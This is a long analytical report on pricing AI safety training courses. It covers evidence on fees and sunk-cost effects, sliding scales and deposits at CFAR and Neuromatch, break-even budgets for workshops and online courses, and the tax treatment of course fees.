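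The study did find a sunk-cost effect in a subgroup. Students said whether they would finish a bottle of juice they disliked, and whether the answer depended on its price. About 45% gave answers that suggested a reluctance to waste money. When these students paid nothing, their attendance was 11 percentage points lower than when they paid the full price, though their exam results were no worse. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is shaky because bigger discounts went with higher attendance at the last session among the other students, which no theory of sunk costs predicts. The two opposite results cancel out in the full sample, and the difference between the groups could be real or partly due to chance.

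Experiments outside education are also mixed. Ketel and colleagues review studies of water purifier in Zambia and bed nets in Kenya, where people who paid more were not significantly more likely to use what they had bought. These products cost less than a dollar, perhaps too little for anyone to mind wasting it. In Ecuador, free school uniforms, which usually cost families about $25, lowered attendance by about two percentage points from a level above 90%, according to slides by Oosterbeek, *Does paying for education affect attendance?*

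Berry and Mukherjee offered places in after-school tutoring in Delhi's slums at random prices, then gave random discounts to families who accepted (*Pricing Private Education in Urban India*, 2019). Families willing to pay more sent their children to more classes, which is a screening effect. But children whose families ended up paying less were less likely to drop out. Each payment of a recurring fee gives a family a new reason to leave, and this can outweigh any wish to get value from earlier payments.

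The tutoring didn't improve test scores. One possible explanation, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Private Tutoring Prices on Student Attendance and Performance*, is that children who turned down the expensive offers went to other classes that were just as good.

### Evidence from online courses

Online courses are closer in format to many AI safety courses, but the evidence on their prices is weaker because researchers have mostly had to compare groups they did not assign at random. Littenberg-Tobias and colleagues studied four online courses for teachers and school leaders, with about 50,000 registrations. The material was free in all four courses. A certificate cost $49 in two of them, and a donor-funded coupon made it free in the other two.

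With the coupon, 13% of participants signed up for the certificate track, compared with 3% without it. Of those who signed up, 47% of the free group earned the certificate, compared with 41% of those who had paid. The free group should have finished less often if people finished mainly because they had paid. Of everyone who registered, about 6.3% earned the certificate with the coupon and 1.4% without it.

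An entrance survey helps explain why. About three-quarters of certificate-track learners intended to complete all the assessments, whether or not they had paid, compared with roughly half of everybody else. People who signed up for a certificate seem to have been more likely to plan to finish already, and signing up may also have given them a goal. Coupon and paying learners both watched more videos and spent more days on the course than ordinary participants, but the coupon learners' lead was about half a standard deviation smaller. The courses also differed in content, so the six-point gap in completion is not a reliable estimate of a free certificate's effect.

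The same researchers found the opposite in an expensive programme. MIT sold four online courses on quantum computing for $3,900, and 32 employees of IBM, which sponsored the programme, attended free. They completed 50% of the courses they enrolled in, while the 101 other participants completed 77%. The IBM employees never opened about a quarter of their courses. When only opened courses are counted, the gap narrows to 68% against 85%.

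These groups are small, and the IBM employees were older and much more likely to have a doctorate. Still, this is the best evidence here on what may happen when an employer pays. The employee has no money at stake, and some people will accept a free place and then not use it. A provider that sells places to companies should probably expect more no-shows among their employees than among people who pay for themselves.

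*Effects of Payment on User Engagement in Online Courses* (Goli, Chintagunta and Sriram, 2022) tries to separate the effect of wanting a certificate from the effect of having paid for it. It uses data from more than 70 courses on Coursera, where people could pay for a certificate, and follows each user through the course to control for lasting differences between payers and non-payers. It estimates that wanting the certificate raised engagement by 8% to 9%, and that having paid raised it by 17% to 20%. But the sunk-cost effect of having paid faded within a few weeks, while the certificate effect lasted until people had the grade they needed.

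The method can't fully account for people who pay because they have just become more motivated. Somebody who gets a promising job interview might buy the certificate and study harder in the same week, and the estimate would count the extra study as an effect of paying. The estimate has also changed. In 2019 the University of Michigan's *Research shows certificates boost MOOC completion rates* reported that paying and wanting the certificate together raised completion by 10% to 12%.

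Higher payment rates don't always come with more effort, either. *More Likely to Pay but Less Engaged* (Lu, Bradlow and Hutchinson, 2024), a study of over 67,000 users, found that they were more likely to pay but less engaged when a platform released all of a marketing course at once instead of week by week. A fixed weekly schedule may do more for completion than a fee.

People on paid courses finish more often, but mostly not because they paid. Much of the gap comes from who signs up. The sunk-cost effect is probably real for some people at some prices, but in Jamaica it came to only one or two extra classes out of ten, and the boost that Goli and colleagues estimated from Coursera's data wore off within weeks.

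### What carries over to AI safety applicants

No AI safety programme appears to have randomized its price, so all of this evidence comes from people who differ from applicants to AI safety programmes in income, motivation or both. The Dutch students are probably the nearest match, since they had signed up and attended the first session before the price changed.

Using a fee to screen out less motivated applicants is least useful where programmes already select. An applicant who has completed ARENA's form, coding assessment and interview has spent hours showing that they are serious. Organizers would learn little more about motivation by adding a fee, which would mostly sort successful applicants by how much money they have and how much risk they can take. A course that accepts anyone, as Lens Academy does, has more to gain from a fee that puts off casual sign-ups, but its organizers could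 instead ask for a short piece of written work or take a refundable deposit.

The benefits of business training go largely to the owner, so it makes some sense to give places to the owners who will pay most for them. But much of the benefit of AI safety training goes to other people, so willingness to pay is a poorer measure of its value. A graduate who plans to work on AI policy for a small nonprofit may do a lot of good and earn little from it, while an engineer who wants a better-paid job at an AI company might pay several times as much for the course. A fee would favour the engineer, even if the programme would rather have the graduate.

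The Jamaican figures can't be used to estimate how much a fee would change enrolment in AI safety courses, because even a quarter of the cost in Jamaica was roughly a month's profit for the median firm. A software engineer who attends ARENA already gives up about a month's pay, so a fee of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to change their decision. A student in a low-income country, like the Tanzanian families, could want the course but be unable to pay for it. Any fee for such a mixed group will barely affect some people and exclude others.

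Free alternatives should make enrolment more sensitive to price than it was in Jamaica, since an applicant who doesn't want to pay can take BlueDot's course. But if the people who are put off learn the same things elsewhere, as may have happened in Delhi, the fee reduces the programme's enrolment while doing very little harm to the field. People who needed the mentor or the introductions that only the paid programme offered would still lose out.

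The sunk-cost effect may have little room to raise attendance. The Dutch students who paid the full price attended 86% of their tutorials, and nearly everyone who has moved to London for a full-time bootcamp will attend whatever they paid. Part-time online courses lose more people, so a fee could help them more. But if its effect fades as it did on Coursera, it would suit a six-day course better than the six-week version. Monthly instalments might keep the cost fresh in people's minds, or they might prompt people to leave, as in Delhi.

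A programme that starts charging will have trouble seeing these effects in its own records. Its completion rate may rise only because fewer people enrolled, and it will have no record of those who saw the price and never applied. Asking applicants what they would pay is not a reliable substitute, since more than half of the Jamaican buyers failed to pay in full even after signing a commitment.

A large programme could run an experiment instead. Littenberg-Tobias and colleagues suggest randomly assigning coupons for part of the price, to see whether a small payment keeps people committed without putting many off. An AI safety course could quote different prices at random to the people it accepts, which would show how many enrol at each price. It could then give surprise discounts to some of those who agree to pay, which would isolate the sunk-cost effect. The experiment would need about 200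 people at each of two prices to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 80% to 90%. A bootcamp with 30 places would need more than 13 cohorts to reach 400 people, but BlueDot trains thousands of people a year and could do it much sooner.

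## Sliding scales, scholarships and refundable deposits

A programme that charges fees can stay accessible by charging some people less, waiving the fee for people who can't pay, or refunding it later. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit, has done all of these. Its reasoning workshops brought people into AI safety, and its staff also helped run workshops that openly recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group.

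### CFAR's income scale

From 2012 to 2020, CFAR charged a flat $3,900, with scholarships for some people. Close to 2,000 people attended its multi-day events in those years. Salamon (2025), in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, points out that $3,900 when CFAR started was worth roughly $5,500 in 2025 dollars, so the price fell every year in real terms.

CFAR restarted its workshops in November 2025 with a sliding scale, a price that rises with the participant's income. People who earned more than $170,000 a year paid $5,000, and people who earned less than $75,000 or were under 25 paid $2,000. Everyone else paid something in between. CFAR's website now lists a lowest price of $1,900 and a top price of $4,900, which applies from an income of $175,000 plus $25,000 for each dependent. These prices include meals and a bed, usually in a shared room.

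CFAR publishes no formula for incomes between the two ends of the scale. The table assumes that the price rises in a straight line and that no applicant has dependents.

| Applicant | Flat price, 2012–2020 | 2025 scale | Current scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 22, earning $20,000 | $3,900 | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| Nonprofit researcher, 30, earning $100,000 | $3,900 | About $2,790 | $2,650 |
| Software engineer, 35, earning $200,000 | $3,900 | $5,000 | $4,900 |

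With two children, the engineer would pay about $4,400 on the current scale.

Even the lowest price is a lot for the student, at almost 10% of their income, compared with about 2.5% of the engineer's. Because of the age rule, a 24-year-old earning $200,000 at an AI company pays $1,900, which is $750 less than the nonprofit researcher pays on half that salary. Age is easy to check and most people under 25 earn little, but some who work at AI companies earn a lot.

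Any income scale depends on applicants reporting their income honestly. If the engineer claimed to earn $70,000, they would save $3,000. Checking payslips would prevent this, but it takes staff time and may offend applicants, who would be spending five days with the organizers. For a workshop of about 25 people, trusting them is probably cheaper.

### Neuromatch's country scale

Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school in computational neuroscience and deep learning, adjusts its prices by country. Students work full-time for two or three weeks in small groups, each led by a paid teaching assistant. It resembles many AI safety courses more closely than business training in Jamaica does, because it teaches technical material to an international group of students and young researchers.

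Neuromatch Academy's first school, in July 2020, had 1,757 students from 64 countries. Van Viegen, Akrami and colleagues (2020) report in *Neuromatch Academy* that the organizers adjusted their already modest fees to national median wages and offered waivers. About 5,000 other people registered to work through the free materials on their own. Of the enrolled students, 86.7% attended more than half of the classes, which van Viegen and colleagues compare with retention of 5–10% in large open online courses. The pricing can't explain much of this, because the students had applied for their places and each worked with a group and a teaching assistant every day.

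A 2024 copy of Neuromatch's *course fee* calculator sets the price as

fee = *c* × ($400 + $400*r* + $1,200*rj*)

where *c* is a factor for the student's country, *r* is 1 if an employer or supervisor pays and 0 otherwise, and *j* is 1 for people who work in industry and 0 for everyone else. The factor is 1.0 for the United States, 0.9 for Germany, 0.4 for Poland and 0.1 for India. An American who pays for the course personally owes $400, and an Indian $40. A German doctoral student whose supervisor pays owes $720, and an American company that sends an engineer owes $2,000. Neuromatch has revised its fees since then, so the current amounts may differ.

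This formula takes almost no work to run, because applicants only choose from three menus. It also charges employers more than individuals, which fits the earlier argument about who benefits. But a company could save $1,600 by telling an engineer to enrol as self-funded and claim the fee back as an expense.

The country factor comes from gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which Neuromatch admits is a flawed measure because it leaves out inequality. A student from a rich family in Delhi, for example, pays a tenth of what a waiter in Chicago pays. The Conservation Planning Specialist Group, which trains people to plan the protection of species, introduced country-based fees in 2026. Its index, described in *Country-based pricing*, uses GDP adjusted for local prices. Poor countries look less poor on that measure because many things are cheaper there, so it tends to produce smaller discounts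 than Neuromatch's unadjusted figures.

The factors also need updating. According to Neuromatch's monthly update *October 2025* (2025), the organization had not changed them since 2021. Staff proposed using newer figures and comparing each country with the average high-income country instead of the United States. Because that average is lower than American income, the change would raise the factor for many countries. It would also raise costs, since Neuromatch uses the same factors to set teaching assistants' pay.

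Neuromatch's finances show how a scale like this can come under strain. In 2025 it revised its payment process and added a non-refundable processing fee. Neuromatch's *August 2025* (2025) reports that tuition-based revenue rose by 66%, but the accompanying figures show that total fees fell slightly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,102 | 1,592 |
| Average fee | $147 | $188 |
| Total fees | $309,546 | $298,611 |
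| Payments to teaching assistants | $210,126 | $147,344 |
| Left after these and other direct costs | $75,829 | $123,200 |

The surplus rose by 62%, or about $47,000. Payments to teaching assistants fell by about $63,000, which accounts for the whole increase. The higher average fee roughly made up for having fewer students.

Enrolment fell again in 2026, to 1,257, although the students came from 111 countries, up from 96 the year before (Neuromatch's *July 2026* (2026)). Enrolment had been falling for several years before the processing fee, so the fee can't explain the whole decline. About 55% of all alumni come from low- and middle-income countries, and Neuromatch's *Mission & Strategy* notes that a growing share of students pay much-reduced rates. The sliding scale seems to be reaching the people it was meant for. But each student from India brings in a tenth as much as a comparable American,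 and Neuromatch now worries about whether it can afford the reduced rates.

### Scholarships and who asks for them

A scholarship leaves the published price unchanged and lets people ask to pay less. The applicants with the least money then bear the work and embarrassment of asking, and some will see the price and never apply.

The economist Susan Dynarski and colleagues sent high-achieving students from low-income families a promise of four years' free tuition at the University of Michigan, with no aid forms to fill in. Most of these students would have qualified for similar aid anyway, but 68% of those who got the promise applied, compared with 26% of a control group. A summer course is a much smaller decision than a degree, but the result suggests that telling people exactly what they would pay attracts more applicants than advertising "scholarships available".

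CFAR has scholarship money for "promising participants" at every workshop and invites people to mention cost in their admissions interview. In 2025 Salamon invited people who couldn't afford $2,000 to apply for aid if they believed they would bring a lot to the workshop. Confident people find it easier to make that claim. A student who is unsure whether they belong in the field may not ask for aid, and may also worry that asking will hurt their chances of admission.

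Neuromatch avoids this problem by deciding on admission first. Students who can't pay then reduce the fee in the payment portal, without writing to anyone. In 2024 it offered every student a waiver and asked those who could manage part of the fee to pay it. This takes very little staff time, but some people who could have paid will take the waiver.

The rules have become stricter. In 2026 Neuromatch asked students to seek funding from their department, supervisor, graduate school and any existing fellowship before it would reduce the fee, and it supplies email templates for these requests. It reserved full hardship support for exceptional cases, and students who receive that support still pay the processing fee, which also varies by country. The policy probably brings in money from universities that would otherwise have paid nothing. But students heard about their places in mid-April and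 had to pay by May 10. Neuromatch doesn't send universities an invoice before payment, so a student whose department agrees to help may have to pay first and wait to be reimbursed.

Fewer applicants would have to ask for a discount if a programme listed its lower prices next to the full one, with a plain rule for who qualifies for each. The programme could also ask every accepted applicant what they can pay, so that nobody has to raise the subject.

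### Refunds and deposits

CFAR and Neuromatch treat people who regret enrolling very differently. A CFAR participant who decides two weeks after returning home that the workshop wasn't worth it can ask for a refund. This moves the financial risk from the participant to CFAR, which has already paid for food and lodging, but the participant still has to pay up to $4,900 upfront.

Neuromatch gives refunds for any reason only until it matches students to groups, usually in early June. After that, under its *Course Refund Policy*, a student needs a serious reason, such as losing their funding or falling severely ill. Finding the course too hard doesn't count. Neuromatch hires teaching assistants according to the number of students, and a group suffers when someone leaves. Refunds came to less than 3% of its fees in 2025.

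A refundable deposit works the opposite way to CFAR's guarantee, because participants get their money back if they attend or finish. In early 2025, Gergely and Kōshin invited applications in *Announcement* for a six-week online course in learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data and how much data it needs. The course took four hours a week and introduced participants to mathematical work on AI alignment. Gergely worked at ALTER, an AI safety research organization, and Kōshin at the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training centre. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, paid for the refunds.

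The *Announcement* set a $200 registration fee, due after the organizers chose the cohort. Participants would get back $25 for each week they attended and $50 for completing the course, up to the full $200. Someone who left after three weeks would get back $75 and lose $125. Someone who stayed through the last week would get $75 for attending it and completing the course, or almost $19 an hour for that week.

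A deposit gives people a reason to attend that doesn't depend on the sunk-cost effect, because they get each $25 back only by attending another class. The refund should matter more to a student than to a well-paid engineer.

If the deposit works and everyone finishes, it raises no money. When 20 people pay $200 each and all finish, the organizers collect $4,000 and return $4,000. They also pay transaction charges, which would be $160 at Neuromatch's rate of about 4% of fees, and somebody has to record attendance and send the refunds. If five of the 20 leave after three weeks, the organizers keep $625, but a programme that budgeted for this money would be relying on people to drop out. ARIA or another funder still has to pay for the teaching.

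Even a refundable deposit can exclude people who have little cash, as a fee did in Jamaica. Organizers can lower or waive it for them, but those participants then have less at stake. Organizers also need to decide in advance what happens to the deposit when someone is ill, to avoid a dispute over $25.

Gergely and Kōshin do not appear to have published a completion rate, so it isn't clear whether the deposit worked. In related research, Catherine Yeung of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and Lee Yih Hwai of the National University of Singapore compared refunds with upfront waivers in several experiments with hundreds of undergraduates. In one, students read about a publisher that sold a writing guide in small portions. Some learned that their university would cover the fee, and others that they would pay first and be refunded later. Students in the refund groups thought more about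 the benefits of learning, reported more determination and were more likely to return to the material, according to CUHK Business School's *The problem with free courses*.

Yeung attributes this to people asking what they will get for a payment, even a temporary one. Waivers attract more sign-ups, so Yeung recommends them for short, one-off training and refunds for longer learning. The experiment's result is encouraging for deposits, but returning to a writing guide is much easier than finishing six weeks of mathematics. The experiment's refund also didn't depend on attendance, while the main feature of the learning theory course's deposit is that its refund does.

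### What free tuition leaves to pay

Tuition is often a small part of what a course costs the participant. The Computational Neuroscience Imbizo, a summer school in Cape Town, has three levels of scholarship, all of which waive the €1,550 course fee. The highest also covers all of the student's travel costs, the middle level covers part of them, and the lowest covers none. Students at every level pay their own visa costs.

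The table compares such costs with a fee of $400, roughly what the Cooperative AI Foundation charges students and what Neuromatch charged self-funded Americans under its 2024 formula. The flight and visa prices are rough assumptions.

| Remaining cost | Amount | Compared with a $400 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa | $150 | Less than half |
| Long-haul return flight | $900 | More than twice |
| Three full-time weeks without pay, at $15 an hour | $1,800 | Four and a half times |
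| Three weeks without pay, on a salary of $150,000 | About $8,650 | More than 21 times |

Some people lose no pay by taking a full-time course. A doctoral student may keep a stipend during it, and Neuromatch runs its courses in July, when many universities are on holiday. But according to Neuromatch's *Courses*, students work eight hours a day, must attend during the day in their local time, and can miss no more than two days if they want a certificate. Few people could combine that with a job. BlueDot's six-week course takes about five hours a week, so most employed people can take it without losing pay. For them, a part-time timetable is worth far more than a waiver of a $400 fee.

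A programme with $1,800 to spend on access could waive the fee for four or five people, or replace three weeks' wages for one. Waivers help more people, but only those who can already take the time off and pay for travel. For a residential bootcamp, a few travel grants may widen access more than a lower price for everyone.

Sanctions can keep students out even when tuition is free. Neuromatch's 2024 calculator gave Iran a factor of zero, so tuition there was free, but US sanctions still required the organization to have a government licence to teach people living in Iran. On April 30, 2026, ten days before the enrolment deadline, Neuromatch (2026) announced that the Treasury had refused to renew the licence. A lack of suitable payment methods can also be a barrier. Neuromatch added more than ten that month, including India's UPI, according to its *April 2026* (2026).

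### Signs that price is deciding who comes

The most direct sign that a fee may be deterring people is that accepted applicants decline their places. A programme can check whether price is the reason by recording what happens to each group at each stage. Here is an invented example.

| Applicants' countries | Applied | Accepted | Asked for aid | Enrolled | Enrolled, of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
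| High-income | 100 | 40 | 6 | 32 | 80% |
| Low- and middle-income | 80 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40% |

Two-thirds of accepted applicants enrolled overall, but those from poorer countries were half as likely to enroll as those from richer ones. Applicants from poorer countries were also less likely to be accepted, but a discount wouldn't change that because it results from selection. The same table by income and by career would show whether students or nonprofit staff were declining places while engineers at companies took them up. It is best to collect income in broad bands after the admission decision, so that nobody suspects it affected the outcome.

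These records need to count people rather than applications. Neuromatch received 3,582 student applications for 2026, according to its *March 2026* (2026), and usually accepts 85–90% of applicants. If each application had come from a different person, about 40% of those accepted would have enrolled. But one person could submit up to three applications, so the true share is higher, and these totals don't show how many people turned down a place.

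People also decline for reasons other than price, such as a visa refusal or a better offer. A course can test whether price was the reason by offering a free place to a random half of those who decline. If many of them accept and few of the other half change their minds, the price was keeping people out. This is more reliable than asking, because people may say "too expensive" to be polite when they thought the course wasn't good enough.

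Aid requests are harder to interpret. A course may receive no requests because everyone can afford the price, or because it put off everyone who would have asked. If requests rise after the organizers explain the aid more clearly, some people had probably been going without it. Neuromatch's guide to finding tuition money had more than 1,400 views by the end of April 2026, which suggests that many people were concerned about cost, although some may have viewed it more than once.

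A programme that introduces a fee should also compare its participants with those in its last few free cohorts. A single bootcamp of 30 is too small for this comparison, because a fall from ten participants from poorer countries to seven could easily be chance. The comparison can also mislead when discounts are large. Neuromatch's share of students from poorer countries has grown while its total enrolment has fallen. This could mean that the sliding scale is attracting people who pay $40, the full price is driving away people who would have to pay $400, or both. To tell which, Neuromatch would need to know how many accepted students at each price turned down their place.

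## Working out what a course can earn

Discounts and waivers affect how much a course earns as well as who can afford it. A programme can estimate its earnings in advance:

surplus = *N* × (*p* − *m*) − *F*

where *N* is the number of people who enrol, *p* is the average price they pay, *m* is the marginal cost per person and *F* is the fixed costs, which stay the same however many people enrol. A negative surplus is a loss.

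The programme breaks even when the surplus is zero, so *N* × (*p* − *m*) = *F*. Dividing both sides by *p* − *m* gives

break-even enrolment = *F* / (*p* − *m*)

rounded up to a whole person. This works only if *p* is higher than *m*. Otherwise every extra participant adds to the loss.

The average price *p* is what people pay on average after discounts, waivers and refunds, so it can be far below the listed price. Suppose an online course has a listed price of $400, fixed costs of $6,000 and a marginal cost of $100 per person. If everyone pays in full, it breaks even with 20 people. If half the participants pay half price, the average falls to $300 and the course needs 30 people. The average price has fallen by only a quarter, but break-even enrolment has risen by half because each person now contributes $200 towards the fixed costs instead of $300.

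The formula also shows how far enrolment can fall before a price rise leaves the programme worse off. At $500 instead of $400, each participant contributes $400 to the fixed costs instead of $300, so the programme is worse off only if enrolment falls by more than a quarter. Enrolment usually does fall as the price rises, so a budget that raises *p* without lowering *N* usually overstates what the course will earn.

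### A residential workshop

CFAR's workshops are a good example because CFAR publishes its prices and some of its results. AI safety programmes also use the workshop format. At BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* (2026), 24 people spent four days in Berkeley reading about AI risks, debating them and planning their careers.

Suppose 25 people attend a workshop that uses CFAR's 2025 price scale. If ten pay $5,000, eight pay $3,500 and seven pay $2,000, the income is $92,000, or $3,680 per person.

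*What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025) describes a typical workshop as having about 25 guests and 12 staff and volunteers. About seven of the 12 are staff, according to CFAR's funding page on Manifund. In 2025, Green Gulch Farm, a Zen centre near San Francisco, charged $3,000 a night for a guest house that sleeps 12, including three meals. That is $250 per person per night when the house is full, or $1,250 for five nights. Its conference rooms cost $750 a day from Monday to Thursday and $800 a day from Friday to Sunday. The other amounts in the table are assumptions.

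| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' food and lodging | 25 × $1,250 | $31,250 |
| Handbooks, supplies and follow-up coaching calls | 25 × $250 (assumed) | $6,250 |
| Staff and volunteers' food and lodging | 12 × $1,250 | $15,000 |
| Teaching room | Thursday to Sunday | $3,150 |
| Staff pay during the workshop | 7 people × 5 days × $400 (assumed) | $14,000 |
| Planning and admissions | 200 hours × $50 (assumed) | $10,000 |
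| Staff and volunteers' travel | Assumed | $5,000 |
| Total | | $84,650 |

The first two rows give a marginal cost of $1,500 per person, and the other rows add up to fixed costs of $47,150. The workshop makes a surplus of $7,350 and breaks even with 22 people. Using the top price of $5,000 instead of the average would have wrongly put the break-even point at 14 people.

Lodging costs rise in steps. Three guest houses hold 36 people, so a 37th would require a fourth house. A careful organizer would drop one volunteer to avoid that cost.

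The next table shows what happens if five fewer people come, or if more of them need aid.

| Change | People | Average price | Income | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $3,680 | $92,000 | $7,350 |
| Five fewer, with the same average price | 20 | $3,680 | $73,600 | −$3,550 |
| Five fewer, all of whom would have paid $5,000 | 20 | $3,350 | $67,000 | −$10,150 |
| Five fewer, all of whom would have paid $2,000 | 20 | $4,100 | $82,000 | $4,850 |
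| Five of those paying $2,000 attend free instead | 25 | $3,280 | $82,000 | −$2,650 |

Losing five people who pay the top price costs the workshop $17,500, while losing five who pay the lowest costs it only $2,500. Even the lowest price, $2,000, is $500 above the marginal cost, so filling an empty place at that price is better than leaving it empty. A free place for someone who would otherwise stay away costs CFAR $1,500, not $5,000. But five free places raise the break-even enrolment to 27, more than the workshop is designed for.

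CFAR's own results have been worse than this. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, CFAR set its 2025 fees to cover the workshops' marginal cost and a little of the organization's standing costs. The first workshop, in November 2025, lost about $28,400. Salamon explains that results depend on how many staff and participants attend and how much financial aid CFAR gives, and that 25 people paying full price would produce a profit. In the example, that profit would be $40,350. With the same costs, CFAR would lose about as much as it did in November if 25 people paid an average of $2,250.

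Salamon planned about four workshops for 2026 and forecast a combined loss of about $130,600. If each lost as much as November's, the total would be $113,600. The other $17,000 is presumably for renting a venue in Austin, since CFAR owns one in Bodega Bay, California. CFAR says on its website that the price covers the workshop and about half of CFAR's operating expenses. This doesn't fit the recent figures, though it may have been true of earlier workshops.

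### From marginal cost to full cost

The $84,650 is the cost of running one more workshop. It includes staff pay because CFAR now pays its instructors by the hour. It doesn't include the costs that CFAR has whether or not the workshop takes place. For 2026, Salamon expected CFAR to spend $72,000 on general administration and $25,000 on curriculum development. Spread over four workshops, these costs add $24,250 to each, which would turn the example's surplus of $7,350 into a loss of $16,900.

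The share also depends on how many workshops happen. After January 2026, the next workshop CFAR announced was for September 30 to October 4 (*Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, 2026). If only two workshops run that year, each would have to cover $48,500.

A programme without good records could start from another organization's rate. Bodega Marine Laboratory adds 36% to the bill of any group from outside the University of California to recover indirect costs such as maintenance and administration (*Housing and Conference Rates*, 2025). Applying that rate to the workshop's $84,650 gives about $30,500 for indirect costs, which is between the two estimates from CFAR's budget.

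Readers of accounts can easily confuse the two kinds of cost. CFAR's overview of its 2018 finances counts only each programme's marginal expenses, leaving out salaries and most venue costs. Salaries made up about a quarter of the $2.6 million CFAR spent that year, or roughly $650,000. A workshop could therefore look profitable while the organization needed large donations to stay open.

### What charging adds to the costs

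Charging fees creates extra work for a programme. The table estimates the added cost for the 25-person workshop. The hours are assumptions, valued at $50 each, and the payment charges use Neuromatch's rate of about 4% of fees.

| Added cost | What it involves | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Finding people who will pay, beyond the outreach a free workshop needs | $2,000 |
| Billing | Payment charges of $3,680, plus ten hours of invoices and reminders | $4,180 |
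| Aid decisions | Reading requests, setting individual prices and replying | $500 |
| Customer service | Answering questions about the price, issuing receipts and handling complaints | $500 |
| Refunds | One dissatisfied participant who paid the average price | $3,680 |
| Total | | $10,860 |

These costs turn the surplus of $7,350 into a loss of $3,510. If the dissatisfied participant had paid $5,000, the loss would be $1,320 bigger.

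Marketing is the hardest of these to predict. Salamon recalls that many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to help others, minded CFAR's old $3,900 price less because they saw it as an altruistic expense. CFAR no longer markets its workshops that way and doesn't know whether they will bring in enough money. An AI safety course could still appeal to that motive, but only among people who already care about AI safety.

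Much of the added work falls on senior staff, whose time rarely appears in a course budget. Dees (2004), in *Putting Nonprofit Business Ventures in Perspective*, warns that a venture can take management time away from a nonprofit's main work, a hidden loss that the income sometimes doesn't justify. Recording staff hours for a few cohorts would help measure this time. CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*, a plan for reporting to a funder, includes the staff hours needed to run a workshop as a measure of efficiency.

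### An online course

Online courses avoid the cost of beds and meals, and they can enrol far more people. If 5,000 of the people BlueDot Impact had trained by July 2026 had each paid $200, it would have received $1 million, about 3% of the $35 million it had raised by then.

The fees would have covered more than 3% of BlueDot's teaching costs, because not all of the money it raised has been spent on courses. We can't work out how much more from its fundraising total.

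Some people would also have chosen not to pay. The table compares full enrolment with two less favourable cases over the same four and a half years. The assumed costs are $75 per person for a facilitator ($600 for each group of eight), $10 per person for payment charges, refunds and questions, and $40,000 a year for a half-time administrator. These are not BlueDot's own costs.

| | 5,000 people pay $200 | 2,500 people pay $200 | 1,500 people pay $200 and 1,000 attend free |
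|---|---|---|---|
| Fee income | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Facilitators | $375,000 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Payments, refunds and questions | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Administrator | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Left for other costs | $395,000 | $107,500 | −$92,500 |

In the best case, the fees leave about $88,000 a year, roughly enough to employ one person. In the worst case, they don't cover the cost of paying facilitators and administering the fees.

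An organisation that runs a free course should compare these results with keeping it free, since it already pays its facilitators. Teaching all 5,000 people free would cost $375,000. Charging $200 and losing half of them would leave $107,500, so the programme would be $482,500 better off but train 2,500 fewer people, which is $193 for each person lost. A donor who values another trained person at more than $193 should prefer to keep the course free, unless the people who leave are those least likely to use the training. BlueDot's donors have given about $7,000 per person trained, so many of them would probably prefer to keep it free.

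For a new provider with 100 participants a year instead of more than 1,000, the same half-time administrator would cost $400 per person, twice the fee. A small course would have to give this work to existing staff and keep its pricing very simple.

### Why nonprofits overestimate their earnings

Other nonprofits have often expected too much from earned income. *Should Nonprofits Seek Profits?* (Foster and Bradach, 2005) describes a youth organization that sold salad dressing for $3.50 a bottle and believed that each bottle cost $3.15 to make. Including unused ingredients and its paid workers' idle hours raised the cost to $10.33, and adding the kitchen manager's salary, the rent and a share of overheads raised it to $90. To break even, the organization would have had to sell 150 times as many bottles, which was more than its kitchen could make.

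A course provider can make the same mistake by comparing its fee with the facilitator's pay and leaving out the director's time and the weeks spent writing sessions it never used. Foster and Bradach also point out that nonprofits confuse revenue with profit because they are used to gifts. A gift of $100,000 leaves almost $100,000 to spend, while $100,000 of sales at a 10% profit margin leaves $10,000.

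Bridgespan, the nonprofit consultancy where Foster and Bradach worked, interviewed executives at 41 organizations that had received grants for earned-income ventures. Cohen, Kohl and Van (2008) cite the main results in *Social Sector Business Ventures*. They report that 71% of the ventures were unprofitable and 24% reported a profit. Half of the organizations that reported a profit had not fully counted their indirect costs, so only about one in eight reported a profit after counting all their costs.

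Other surveys were more encouraging. In one described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2004), 42% of executive directors said their ventures were profitable, 27% said they broke even and 13% said they lost money. The average venture needed $200,000 to start and took two and a half years to break even. Foster and Bradach objected that such surveys tend to miss ventures that have already closed, and that the profits were self-reported. Their own figures were also self-reported, but their sample is more convincing because they drew organizations at random from a list of grant recipients.

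Later research hasn't settled the question. Cohen and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the optimistic surveys to find out which ventures succeed, but couldn't correct for biases in how the survey collected responses. The Seedco Policy Center, part of a New York nonprofit, also concluded that few such ventures make a profit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Few For-Profit Ventures Run by Charities Succeed, Says Report* (2007).

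Rebecca Tekula examined tax forms from 700 social service organizations in New York for 2000 to 2005. As their income from side businesses rose, the share of donations that went to services fell, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Social Enterprises Linked to Poor Performance in Nonprofits*. This is a correlation, and struggling organizations may be more likely to start side businesses.

None of these studies gives a failure rate for courses. Bridgespan left educational institutions out of its sample, and Tekula studied businesses unrelated to the organizations' missions. A nonprofit that charges for a course it already teaches knows the product and has some of the staff it needs. But it is just as likely to leave costs out of the budget, and that mistake explains most of the gap between $3.15 and $90.

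### How tax affects the fee

In the US, a charity whose purpose is education usually pays no federal income tax on a surplus from its courses, because teaching them is part of that purpose. It reports the fees on Form 990 as program service revenue. It may owe corporate income tax, at 21%, on profits from a business that it runs regularly and that isn't substantially related to its purpose. Spending the profits on charitable work doesn't make the business related. An AI safety charity that taught office workers to write better prompts would need advice on whether those courses were substantially related to its purpose.

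The tax exists partly to stop charities from undercutting ordinary companies. Anderson (2005) mentions a similar dispute, in which private health clubs accused the YMCA of unfair competition.

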